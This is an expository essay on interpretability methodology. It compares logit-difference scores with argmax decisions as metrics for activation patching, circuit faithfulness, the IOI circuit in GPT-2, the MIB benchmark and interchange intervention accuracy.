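# Scores or decisions: what circuit analysis and safety enumeration of language models should measure

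## Logits, decisions and the tasks that use them

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, a chatbot uses a separate rule to choose one token based on the logits, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain language models through their internal parts. Researchers typically pick one narrow behaviour, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and look for the parts that produce it. Some also hope to make models safer by listing what a model contains and checking that nothing on the list can produce a harmful behaviour. Both projects must first describe what the model did, either by its logits or by the token it output, and the logits can change while the token stays the same.

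### From a sum to a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer assigns each token of the text a vector, called its embedding, and adds to it layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. It is the embedding plus the output of every layer so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

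For "The Eiffel Tower is in", the position that matters is the last one, at "in". Write $e$ for the embedding there, $a_i$ for the output of attention head $i$ and $m_l$ for the output of the MLP in layer $l$. After the last layer the residual stream is

$$x = e + \sum_i a_i + \sum_l m_l .$$

The network rescales $x$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test animal). Let $w_t$ be the vector for token $t$, with the fixed factors of the rescaling folded in, and let $\rho$ be the root-mean-square size of $x$. The logit of token $t$ is then

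$$z_t = \frac{w_t \cdot x}{\rho} = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w_t \cdot e + \sum_i w_t \cdot a_i + \sum_l w_t \cdot m_l\Big).$$

(GPT-2 uses a close variant that also subtracts the mean of $x$.) So the logit of "Paris" is a sum with one term for each component. But $\rho$ depends on all of $x$, so removing one head changes the divisor in every other term.

Researchers often compare two tokens, such as "Paris" and "Rome". The logit difference $z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}}$ splits up in the same way, with $w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}}$ in place of $w_t$. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, split the logit difference this way on prompts that label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the correct label's logit exceeded the other label's by 0.68 on average when the prompt held twelve examples. Attention in the last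 six layers contributed +0.66, attention in the nine layers before those +0.14, and the late MLPs −0.11. The sum over all components matched the model's output with a mean error of 0.045.

Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Here is a made-up case in which the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Next token | Logit | Probability |
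|---|---|---|
| Paris | 18 | 72.1% |
| the | 17 | 26.5% |
| Rome | 14 | 1.3% |

Adding the same constant $c$ to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every exponential gains a factor $e^c$ that cancels between numerator and denominator. The order of the tokens and the differences between their logits don't change either. A single logit therefore has no meaning on its own, because its zero point is arbitrary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it a "somewhat unprincipled" metric for this reason, though they add that it tends to work in practice.

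Differences do have a meaning. Dividing one softmax probability by another gives $p_a/p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$, so the logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two tokens. If the vocabulary held only those two, the probability of $a$ would be

$$p_a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_a - z_b)}} ,$$

which is the logistic function of the logit difference. With more tokens in play, the same formula gives $a$'s share of the probability that the two of them hold together. In the example the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4, which gives "Paris" 98.2% of their joint probability, though it has only 72.1% of the total.

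The last step is to choose a token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the argmax, which is the token with the highest logit. The alternative, sampling, draws a token at random using the softmax probabilities. With the numbers above, greedy decoding yields "Paris" every time, while sampling yields "Rome" about once in 76 draws. Unless stated otherwise, "the decision" means the argmax.

How secure a decision is depends on the margin, the highest logit minus the second highest:

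$$\Delta = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} .$$

The margin always refers to some set of candidate tokens. Over the whole toy vocabulary it is 1, the gap between "Paris" and "the". Over "Paris" and "Rome" alone it is 4. A logit difference, by contrast, names its two tokens in advance, and it can be negative. It can also stay fixed while the decision changes: raise the logit of "the" from 17 to 19 and the model outputs "the", yet "Paris" still leads "Rome" by 4. (Gao and Gao use the word margin for the difference between their two labels, which is a logit difference in these terms.)

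Rounding errors can change a greedy decision when the margin is small. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states that a small disturbance changes the argmax exactly when some other token gains more on the top token than the gap between them. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) examines 296 cases where rounding noise made a model's greedy output diverge. All but one began at a position where the margin was 0.25 or less. In bfloat16, logits between 16 and 32 can only take values 0.125 apart, so a margin of 0.25 is just two steps, and near ties are common enough to matter.

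### Circuits, ablation and patching

A component's contribution to a logit does not show where the component got its information. A head in a late layer may only copy what ten earlier heads computed. To trace the information back, researchers treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and look for a circuit, the subset of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour.

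Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating the rest of the model, which means replacing the output of every component outside the circuit with something uninformative. One option is to use zeros, but *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) found that they gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. The paper used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies among those prompts and keeps whatever they share. A third option, resampling, uses the component's output on another prompt.

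The choice of reference values can change the result substantially. Gao and Gao kept 67 heads that they had identified in Qwen3-4B and replaced the other heads' output at the final position with averages over ordinary text. The logit difference fell from +1.13 to −0.79, barely above the −0.82 they got by keeping no heads. When they used reference values from matching prompts, a set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the logit difference, far more than a random set of similar size.

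Activation patching is a more selective tool. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

1. The clean run: feed in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations.
2. The corrupted run: feed in "The Colosseum is in" and record the output, which should now favour "Rome".
3. The patched run: feed in "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value stored in the clean run.

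If the third run shifts the output towards "Paris", that component carries some information about which landmark the prompt names. Because both prompts are in English and state a fact about a location, the patch does not pick out components that handle only those properties. Ablating a component, by contrast, would disturb everything it does. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest and plots the effects.

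"Shifts the output" still needs a definition. With LD for the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", Zhang and Nanda use the normalised effect

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} ,$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean result in full. They also define the effect as the rise in the probability of "Paris", and as the fall in the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean run's output, a measure of how far one whole probability distribution lies from another. Or one can just look at which token comes out. Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run. The normalised effect is 3/8, or 0.375. Between the two cities, though, the decision is "Rome" both before and after the patch.

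The procedure also runs in reverse. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two tests can give different results. If an output requires both components A and B, restoring A alone does not restore the output, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone restores the output, but corrupting A alone has no visible effect.

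### Mary, John and the drink

Much of the evidence about circuits comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", for example, the expected next token is "Mary". "Mary" is the indirect object (IO) and "John" is the subject (S), whose two occurrences are labeled S1 and S2. Wang and colleagues generated many such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes them.

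The task suits this kind of work because a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together roughly implement this procedure. Duplicate Token Heads detect the repetition at S2. S-Inhibition Heads use that information to make later heads attend less to "John". Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. A few other heads lower the logit of the correct name.

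To run the circuit on its own, they replaced everything outside it with averages taken over sentences with three unrelated names, where no name is the right answer. They then measured faithfulness, or how closely the circuit reproduces the full model, by the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so it recovered 87%. But the model also has redundancy, which makes it a real example of the "either A or B" case. When they knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that had been doing something else took over the copying.

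The model's measured performance on the task depends on the metric. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Over 100,000 examples, "Mary" had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. But the average probability of "Mary" was 49%, and the rest presumably went mostly to tokens that are neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on IOI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 99.3%, since the prompts and the tokens that count as competitors may differ, but an IOI percentage is hard to interpret without its scoring rule.

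Averages can also hide failures. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the correct name ("Mary had a good day"), so discarding the duplicated name no longer identifies the answer. The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, which still favours the correct name, but the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases.

### Checking every item on a list

These tools can be used to explain a behaviour or to rule one out. Enumeration aims to rule one out by listing every item of some kind, checking each, and concluding that the behaviour cannot occur if no item produces it. The items can be inputs. One IOI template and 100 names give 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs, and a computer can run them all. If the model never outputs the wrong name, such as "John" where "Mary" is correct, then that error cannot happen on that template with those names, given the same software and rounding.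 Nobody can run every text a deployed model might receive, so some researchers propose listing the model's features instead, meaning the directions in its activations that each represent one property of the input. Either way, the conclusion holds only if the list is complete and the check matches the behaviour in question. Even for the 9,900 prompts, somebody must decide whether to check that the right name has the highest logit, that its logit exceeds the wrong name's by some minimum, or that the wrong name's probability stays under some ceiling.

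There are three candidates for what researchers should explain or rule out. A score-level target is a number, usually a logit difference. A decision-level target is the token the model outputs. The third candidate is the full output distribution, which gives the probability of every possible next token.

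## The case for measuring scores

Researchers who look for circuits mostly measure the logit difference, and the main argument for it is that the components' contributions to it are nearly additive. A component therefore adds about the same amount, say 0.8, whether the wrong answer is far ahead or only just ahead. Its effect on a probability depends on the size of that lead, and it usually doesn't change the decision.

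### Why contributions nearly add

For the IOI prompt, let $u = w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}$, so that the logit difference is $\text{LD} = u \cdot x / \rho$. Suppose a patch changes the output of one late head by $\delta$ and every other component's output stays the same. The divisor moves from $\rho$ to $\rho'$, and the new logit difference is

$$\text{LD}' = \frac{u \cdot (x + \delta)}{\rho'} = \frac{\rho}{\rho'}\,\text{LD} + \frac{u \cdot \delta}{\rho'} .$$

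When $\rho'$ is close to $\rho$, the first term is the old logit difference, so the patch adds $u \cdot \delta / \rho$. That amount does not depend on the old logit difference, and two such patches together add the sum of their separate amounts.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this makes the logit difference a natural unit for transformers. A component can easily change it by a fixed amount, such as +1, but cannot easily multiply it by 1.5 or raise a probability by exactly 0.20. They imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a duplicated name by 1. When "John" appears twice, this component adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", whatever the other components do. The probability of "Mary" also rises, but by an amount that depends as much on the other components as on this one. By their estimate, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by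 40, depending on the baseline.

The subtraction also removes effects unrelated to the task. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names, which makes "Mary" more likely but doesn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John". Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 49% and "John" 1.4%, close to the averages for GPT-2 small, and the rest to tokens that are not names. A head that adds 1 to every name's logit would raise "Mary" to 71% but leave the logit difference unchanged.

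Components that push an answer down are also easier to see in logits than in probabilities. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2024) studied how models pick a letter in multiple-choice questions, and note that a component can give one letter a lower-than-average logit. After the softmax, a low logit and an average one can both become probabilities near zero, which hides the demotion. The researchers still plot probabilities next to the logits. Probabilities show how the answer letters compare with the rest of the vocabulary, which matters for greedy decoding. They also allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales, and distinguish a change in the answer letters from a shift in all the logits together.

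The obvious objection to the additivity argument is that a patch can also change $\rho$, the divisor in the final layer normalisation. If a patch makes $\rho$ 5% larger, a logit difference of 3.56 falls to 3.39, even before counting the patched head's own contribution. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore call the causal reading of logits loose, and make it conditional on the model applying no layer normalisation to its output, although real models do apply it. In practice the error is often small. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) observes that the scale varies little between examples in a trained model, and treats the normalisation step as approximately linear. The paper needed this approximation for attention scores, but a similar step precedes the unembedding. This is reassuring for patches between two similar prompts, but less so for an ablation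 that overwrites most of the model at once, where nothing guarantees that $\rho$ stays about the same.

Decisions do not have this problem. The divisor is positive and the same for every token, so it cannot change which token scores highest, except in GPT-2 and some other models, which add a fixed bias after dividing.

The assumption that every other component's output stays the same is probably the weaker one. It holds for direct contributions to the last step, but an early head also changes what later heads and MLPs compute, and those changes are not necessarily additive. Backup heads are the best-known case. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components compensate for about 70% of what an ablated component contributed. The ablation then measures only the remaining 30%, which still shows up on a continuous metric but will seldom be enough to change the chosen token.

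### Four equal heads

A small example shows the problem with the alternatives. Suppose a corrupted IOI prompt has a logit difference of −2.0, which favors "John". Suppose also that restoring the clean output of each of four heads adds exactly 0.8 to that difference. The probabilities below are for "Mary" when "John" is the only alternative.

| Heads restored | Logit difference | Higher logit | Probability of "Mary" | Rise in probability |
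|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | John | 0.12 | |
| 1 | −1.2 | John | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.4 | John | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | +0.4 | Mary | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | +1.2 | Mary | 0.77 | 0.17 |

A researcher usually starts by patching one head at a time. Patching any one of the four brings the logit difference to −1.2, so "John" still leads and a search that records accuracy finds none of them. If the researcher restores the heads one after another and keeps each patch in place, the third changes the answer and the whole effect is attributed to it, although any of the four could have been third. The reverse experiment also misses the heads. The logit difference is +1.2 with all four intact, and corrupting any one lowers it to +0.4, so "Mary" still leads.

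When effects are measured in probability, every head gets some credit, but the third head in the sequence gets about 1.75 times as much as the first for the same contribution. The separate effects also don't add up to the joint effect. Each head alone has an effect of 0.11, for a sum of about 0.45, but the effect of all four together is 0.65. In logit differences, each head has an effect of 0.8, whether alone or at any position in the sequence, and all four together have an effect of 3.2.

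Heimersheim and Nanda show the same pattern in a real model, GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Their rank-based metric jumps at about layer 15, where "Paris" climbs to the top of the ranking, and barely responds to anything else. The probability of "Paris" jumps at about layer 17, though the logit difference rises only modestly there, and the probability is flat after layer 18. Someone would therefore place the important step at layer 15 using only the ranks, but at layer 17 using only the probabilities.

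Researchers run these experiments on many prompts, and average accuracy is not all-or-nothing, but the credit it gives a head depends on how the prompts' logit differences are spread. Suppose that the corrupted logit differences of 1,000 prompts are spread evenly between −4 and 0, so that the mean is still −2.0. Restoring one head corrects every prompt between −0.8 and 0, which is 20% of them. A second head corrects another 20%, and so on, so equal heads get equal credit. If the same prompts all lay between −2.5 and −1.5, restoring one head would correct none of them. Average accuracy therefore measures a component's contribution multiplied by the share of prompts near the threshold, and researchers don't normally know that share unless they have already measured the logit differences.

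### What the metric changed in practice

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of score affects the conclusions of real patching experiments. One experiment concerned Kevin Meng and colleagues' 2022 hypothesis that models look up a fact in their MLP layers at the last token of the subject (in "The Eiffel Tower is in", the last token of "Tower"). Zhang and Nanda ran 145 pairs of factual prompts through GPT-2 XL, which answered 49.0% of them correctly. They patched MLP outputs in windows of five adjacent layers, at every token position. Then they summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

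| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to its embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced with another subject, the last subject token matters more than four times as much as the middle ones if the effect is measured by probability, but about the same if it is measured by logit difference. With random noise instead of a replacement subject, the middle tokens matter more by logit difference. The same activations from the same model can therefore support the hypothesis strongly or hardly at all, depending on the metric. This shows that a sharp peak in a plot of probabilities can come from the shape of the softmax. It does not prove that the logit difference is right, because nobody has independently established where GPT-2 XL stores the location of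 the Eiffel Tower.

Their second result is easier to judge because Wang and colleagues had already found two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10 (the numbers give layer and head), that lower the logit of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted 500 IOI prompts by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", patched in clean outputs one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the mean. They detected both heads when they measured the logit difference, but missed 11.10 when they measured probability.

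In the corrupted runs, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03. A probability can't go below zero, so no head could score lower than −0.03. The cut-off for detection was −0.027, so a harmful head had to lower that probability to about 0.003 to be detected. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and was missed. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original "Mary" started at 0.0005, and probability missed both harmful heads, while the logit difference still found them.

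This is a solid case against probability when the starting value is near zero, but it doesn't show much more than that. In the first of these IOI experiments, both metrics found only one of the three main Name Mover Heads. Changing which names were corrupted made far more difference than changing the metric. When the researchers altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly every technique found all three heads. More importantly for the choice between scores and decisions, Zhang and Nanda did not test accuracy. They compared the logit difference with probability and KL divergence, all of which are continuous, so their recommendation of the logit difference, which later work often cites, rests on comparisons between scores.

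Makelov and colleagues did report a decision measure alongside a score. They worked on IOI in GPT-2 small and wanted to find where the model stores the order of the two names. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the sentence began "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". They then patched activations from one prompt into the other, sometimes a whole component and sometimes only a single direction in its activations. If a patch overwrites the information about order, later heads should copy the wrong name. Their score is the fractional logit difference decrease,

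$$1 - \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{LD}} ,$$

which is 0% if the patch changes nothing and 100% if it brings the two names level. Their decision measure, interchange accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

| What they patched | Logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
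| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One trained direction in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| One direction from the heads' gradients | 111.5% | 45.1% |

In the second row, the patch reduces the average logit difference on these prompts by 46.7%, from about 3.5 to about 1.9. "Mary" is still more than six times as likely as "John", so the prediction rarely changes. Makelov and colleagues argue that a decrease of about 50% from one component is still a large effect, because circuits usually have several components that carry the same signal. Two patches of that size would make the names about equally likely, and three would reliably reverse the prediction. A researcher who recorded only that 4.2% of predictions changed would have concluded that the direction had almost no effect.

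The last row shows that the average score can also mislead in the opposite direction. A decrease of 111.5% means that, on average, the patch pushed the logit difference past zero. Makelov and colleagues take any value above 100% to mean that the wrong name wins more often than not, yet the model predicted the wrong name in only 45.1% of cases. A few prompts with very large decreases may have raised the mean, or a third token may have had the highest logit in some cases.

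There is also an irony in their best example. The direction in the MLP with the 46.7% effect turned out to be an artefact, and exposing it was the purpose of the paper. Patching the whole MLP moved the logit difference slightly the other way. A toy network of theirs shows how a patch can create an effect from nothing. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The first hidden value never reaches the output and the second is always zero, so only the third does any work. Now patch along the diagonal between the first two, using the hidden values for another input $x'$. The hidden values become

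$$\Big(\tfrac{x + x'}{2},\ \tfrac{x' - x}{2},\ x\Big),$$

and the output is $(x' - x) + x = x'$. The patch has full control of the output without touching the one value that normally carries the signal. In the toy network any metric would be fooled. In GPT-2 small, the score registered the artefact as a sizeable partial effect and the decision measure hardly registered it. Sensitivity to partial effects brings in spurious ones along with the real ones, so a researcher needs some other way to tell them apart. Makelov and colleagues did it by splitting the direction into the part that the MLP's output matrix erases and the part that it passes on. The part that could reach the output had an effect of only 13.5% by itself.

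### The benchmark and its two measures

The logit difference is now built into the field's main benchmark. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare methods for finding circuits on tasks that range from IOI to school science questions. Each prompt has a counterfactual partner with a different answer. To test a circuit, they replace the activations outside it with values from the partner and measure $m$, the logit difference between the original answer and the partner's answer. With $C$ for the circuit, $N$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated, faithfulness is

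$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference. Values above 1 are possible because a circuit that includes the helpful heads but omits the harmful ones will have a larger logit difference than the full model. This has caused trouble for years, and Heimersheim and Nanda called it an unsolved problem, because a circuit with only half of the helpful components can look complete if the harmful ones are missing.

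Mueller and colleagues respond by splitting the question in two. Let $C_k$ be the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the model's connections. Their two measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert \, dk .$$

The first, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for methods that find components which help with the task, and higher is better. The second, the integrated circuit-model distance, increases with any departure from the full model, so zero is best. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size and another's have 0.8, their ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, but both have a distance of 0.2. Mueller and colleagues estimate the area by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them.

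On IOI in GPT-2 small, randomly chosen circuits have a distance of 0.75 and the best method has 0.02. On the harder science questions, with the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the best method only gets down to 0.18. For comparison, circuits that recover nothing with half of the connections and everything with all of them score exactly 0.75 if a straight line joins those two points. A weakness of this measure is that half of the area comes from circuits that contain more than half of the model. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections, which are the ones a person might hope to understand, account for about 1% of the area.

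The results also test how far additivity holds when many connections are removed together. The most exact method in the comparison patches each connection separately and measures its true effect on the logit difference. If effects added, ranking connections this way should be hard to beat. On IOI it does best for GPT-2 small, but for Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters its distance is 0.49, against 0.01 for a method that only approximates each effect from gradients. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effect of removing one connection may be a poor predictor of the effect of removing many. The second would be evidence against additivity as a description of total effects, but their experiment does not separate the two.

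Mueller and colleagues concede in a footnote that "No choice of m is perfect" and base their choice on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation. The benchmark's second track tests whether a particular variable, such as the carried digit in an addition, sits at a particular place in the model. On that track they measure interchange accuracy for every task except IOI, for which they compare logits.

### Variance in 2026

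Recent work has mostly examined how stable these measurements are. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, start from the fact that the residual stream is additive. They argue that when an output is a sum of branches, a method should rank one branch above another exactly when patching the first changes the output more. They prove that the leading gradient-based method breaks this rule. That method multiplies the total change in an activation between the corrupted and clean inputs by an average gradient. Their replacement satisfies the rule. It divides the path between the two inputs into small steps and multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation over that step. When they drew fresh samples from the same data, the new method's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as the old method's did, and often more.

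They also found that a circuit can score well on average and very badly on particular prompts. Their measure of unfaithfulness is the gap between the circuit's effect and the full model's effect, divided by the full model's effect. On one prompt about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, it was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections and rose to about 80 when they allowed a larger circuit. The division explains most of this. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, although the two differ by only 0.2. Across prompts, unfaithfulness was highest where the full model's effect was smallest, while the undivided gap was larger where that effect was larger. They measured effects on subject–verb agreement as a difference in probabilities, but the same pattern appeared on IOI, where they used the logit difference. A normalised score on a single prompt therefore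 means little without the number it was divided by.

Wording matters at least as much. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates for the same task produced different circuits, sometimes with almost no overlap, and they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, are more cautious about what such differences mean. They kept the task fixed, varied how common the words in the prompts were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits looked different, but each worked about as well on words from the other frequency groups as on words from its own. The two results are compatible because the second study varied word frequency, not sentence structure.

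Practice varies. Makou and colleagues searched for circuits with a continuous metric, KL divergence, but scored the circuits by accuracy. The family of gradient methods that does best on the benchmark did badly on this score. In the larger Pythia models, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a slower search recovered 79–99%. The tasks, models and range of circuit sizes differ from the benchmark's, so these results don't directly contradict it. But a good distance in logit differences, averaged over all circuit sizes, evidently does not ensure that a small circuit gives the right answer. The choice of which connections to keep mattered even more than the metric. Keeping all outgoing connections from every component in the circuit, instead of only those the search had selected, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

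### Damage and finished circuits

The most awkward problem with the logit difference is that it can rise because a patch has broken the model. In the Eiffel Tower prompts, the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If a patch wrecks the computation completely and leaves every token equally likely, the difference becomes 0. The normalised effect is then 4/8, or 0.5, which credits the patch with restoring half of the behaviour. Yet if "Paris" had a probability of 1.3% in the corrupted run, it now has 0.002%, or one part in about 50,000. The logit difference rose only because the probability of "Rome" fell by a larger factor.

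Heimersheim and Nanda raise this problem and consider it particularly worrying in corrupted runs, where the wrong answer starts with a high probability and so has the furthest to fall. Their remedy is to look at the two answers separately. A patch that restores the information should raise "Paris", while one that does general damage will mainly lower "Rome". This check takes little extra work because the researcher has already computed every logit, but it means the logit difference isn't enough by itself. In their comparison of metrics, accuracy is among those that avoid this kind of false positive, because a badly damaged model almost never ranks "Paris" first.

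Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploring a model, when researchers patch components one at a time and need to see small contributions. But they accept accuracy for confirming a finished circuit, because getting the answer right is, in some sense, what people care about. They expect the choice of metric to matter less at that stage, since all the metrics should agree on a correct circuit.

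Measuring scores and measuring decisions can lead to different conclusions about an incomplete circuit. In the four-head example, a circuit with any three of the heads has a logit difference of +0.4, compared with +1.2 for all four. It still outputs "Mary", so it passes a test of accuracy on that prompt. The three-head circuit is missing a quarter of the mechanism if the researcher set out to explain the +1.2, but it is a complete explanation with one redundant head removed if the researcher set out to explain the output "Mary".

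## The case for measuring decisions

Once a model has chosen a token, the decoding program discards the logits, and whatever the model computes next depends only on the text. Someone who asks where the Eiffel Tower is reads "Paris" whether its logit was 0.1 or 10 above the next highest. If the model is writing a command for another program, that program also receives only the tokens.

The argument for measuring decisions applies mostly once a researcher has a circuit and wants to know whether it does what the model does. An average score is a poor test of that, because a circuit can match the model's average while making different individual choices. Measuring decisions works less well earlier, when the researcher is patching one component at a time, because it misses any component that changes the scores without changing the decision.

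### Equal averages, unequal answers

Suppose two circuits complete the same IOI prompts. Circuit A has a logit difference of +0.5 in favour of the correct name on every prompt. Circuit B has +3 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, so its mean is also 0.5.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit difference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct with greedy decoding | 100% | 50% |
| Correct with sampling | 62% | 54% |

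These percentages assume that the two names are the only candidates. Sampling narrows the gap, because circuit A never gives either name a very high probability, but doesn't eliminate it.

Suppose the full model behaves like circuit A, and its mean logit difference is zero when everything is ablated. Both circuits then have a faithfulness of exactly 1, although circuit B gives a different answer from the model on half the prompts.

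Averaging hides circuit B's errors, but comparing logit differences prompt by prompt solves only part of the problem. A researcher who does this will find that B is off by 2.5 every time, so it doesn't match the model. But the error is the same size whether B gives the model's answer with more confidence or gives the other name. To tell those prompts apart, the researcher has to check B's decision, which is given by whether its logit difference is above or below zero.

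Average accuracy can mislead in the same way. Suppose the full model behaves like circuit B, with a logit difference of +3 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half, and a circuit C has these values swapped. The model and circuit C are each correct on half of the prompts and have the same mean logit difference, but they never give the same answer. A decision-level test of a circuit therefore needs to measure agreement, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model make the same choice.

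### Interchange intervention accuracy

Research on causal abstraction already compares decisions case by case. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher writes a hypothesis as an algorithm with named variables, states which activations in the network should hold each variable, and then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network.

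Their worked example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, then whether those two results are equal. One test goes like this:

1. Run a base input: triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False.
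2. Run a source input in which the first pair doesn't match. Store the algorithm's value for "the first pair matches", and store the network activations that should hold that variable.
3. Run the base input again with the stored values in place. The algorithm now has two pairs that don't match, so it outputs True.
4. Check whether the network outputs True as well.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests that the network passes:

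$$\text{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\text{out}(\mathcal{L}_i) = \text{out}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big]\Big] .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm under the corresponding intervention, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The network in the example produces two numbers, one for True and one for False, but the algorithm produces only a label. The comparison therefore uses the label the numbers translate to and ignores how far apart they are.

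If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy. IIA is a stricter test when the inputs differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that answers all four of its possible inputs correctly but has an IIA of 81.25%. There are 32 possible interventions, one for each of two variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and the network disagreed with the algorithm on six of them. It therefore got every answer right without computing the answers the way the algorithm does. A further training update raised the IIA to 100% while the training loss stayed above zero, so the remaining error in the scores no longer affected any decision in the test.

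A network could also get a high IIA by ignoring the swaps if most of them should leave the answer unchanged. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) deals with this by counting only the interventions that change the output label. Later work applied the measure to larger models, including the language model Alpaca in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) still uses IIA to measure faithfulness.

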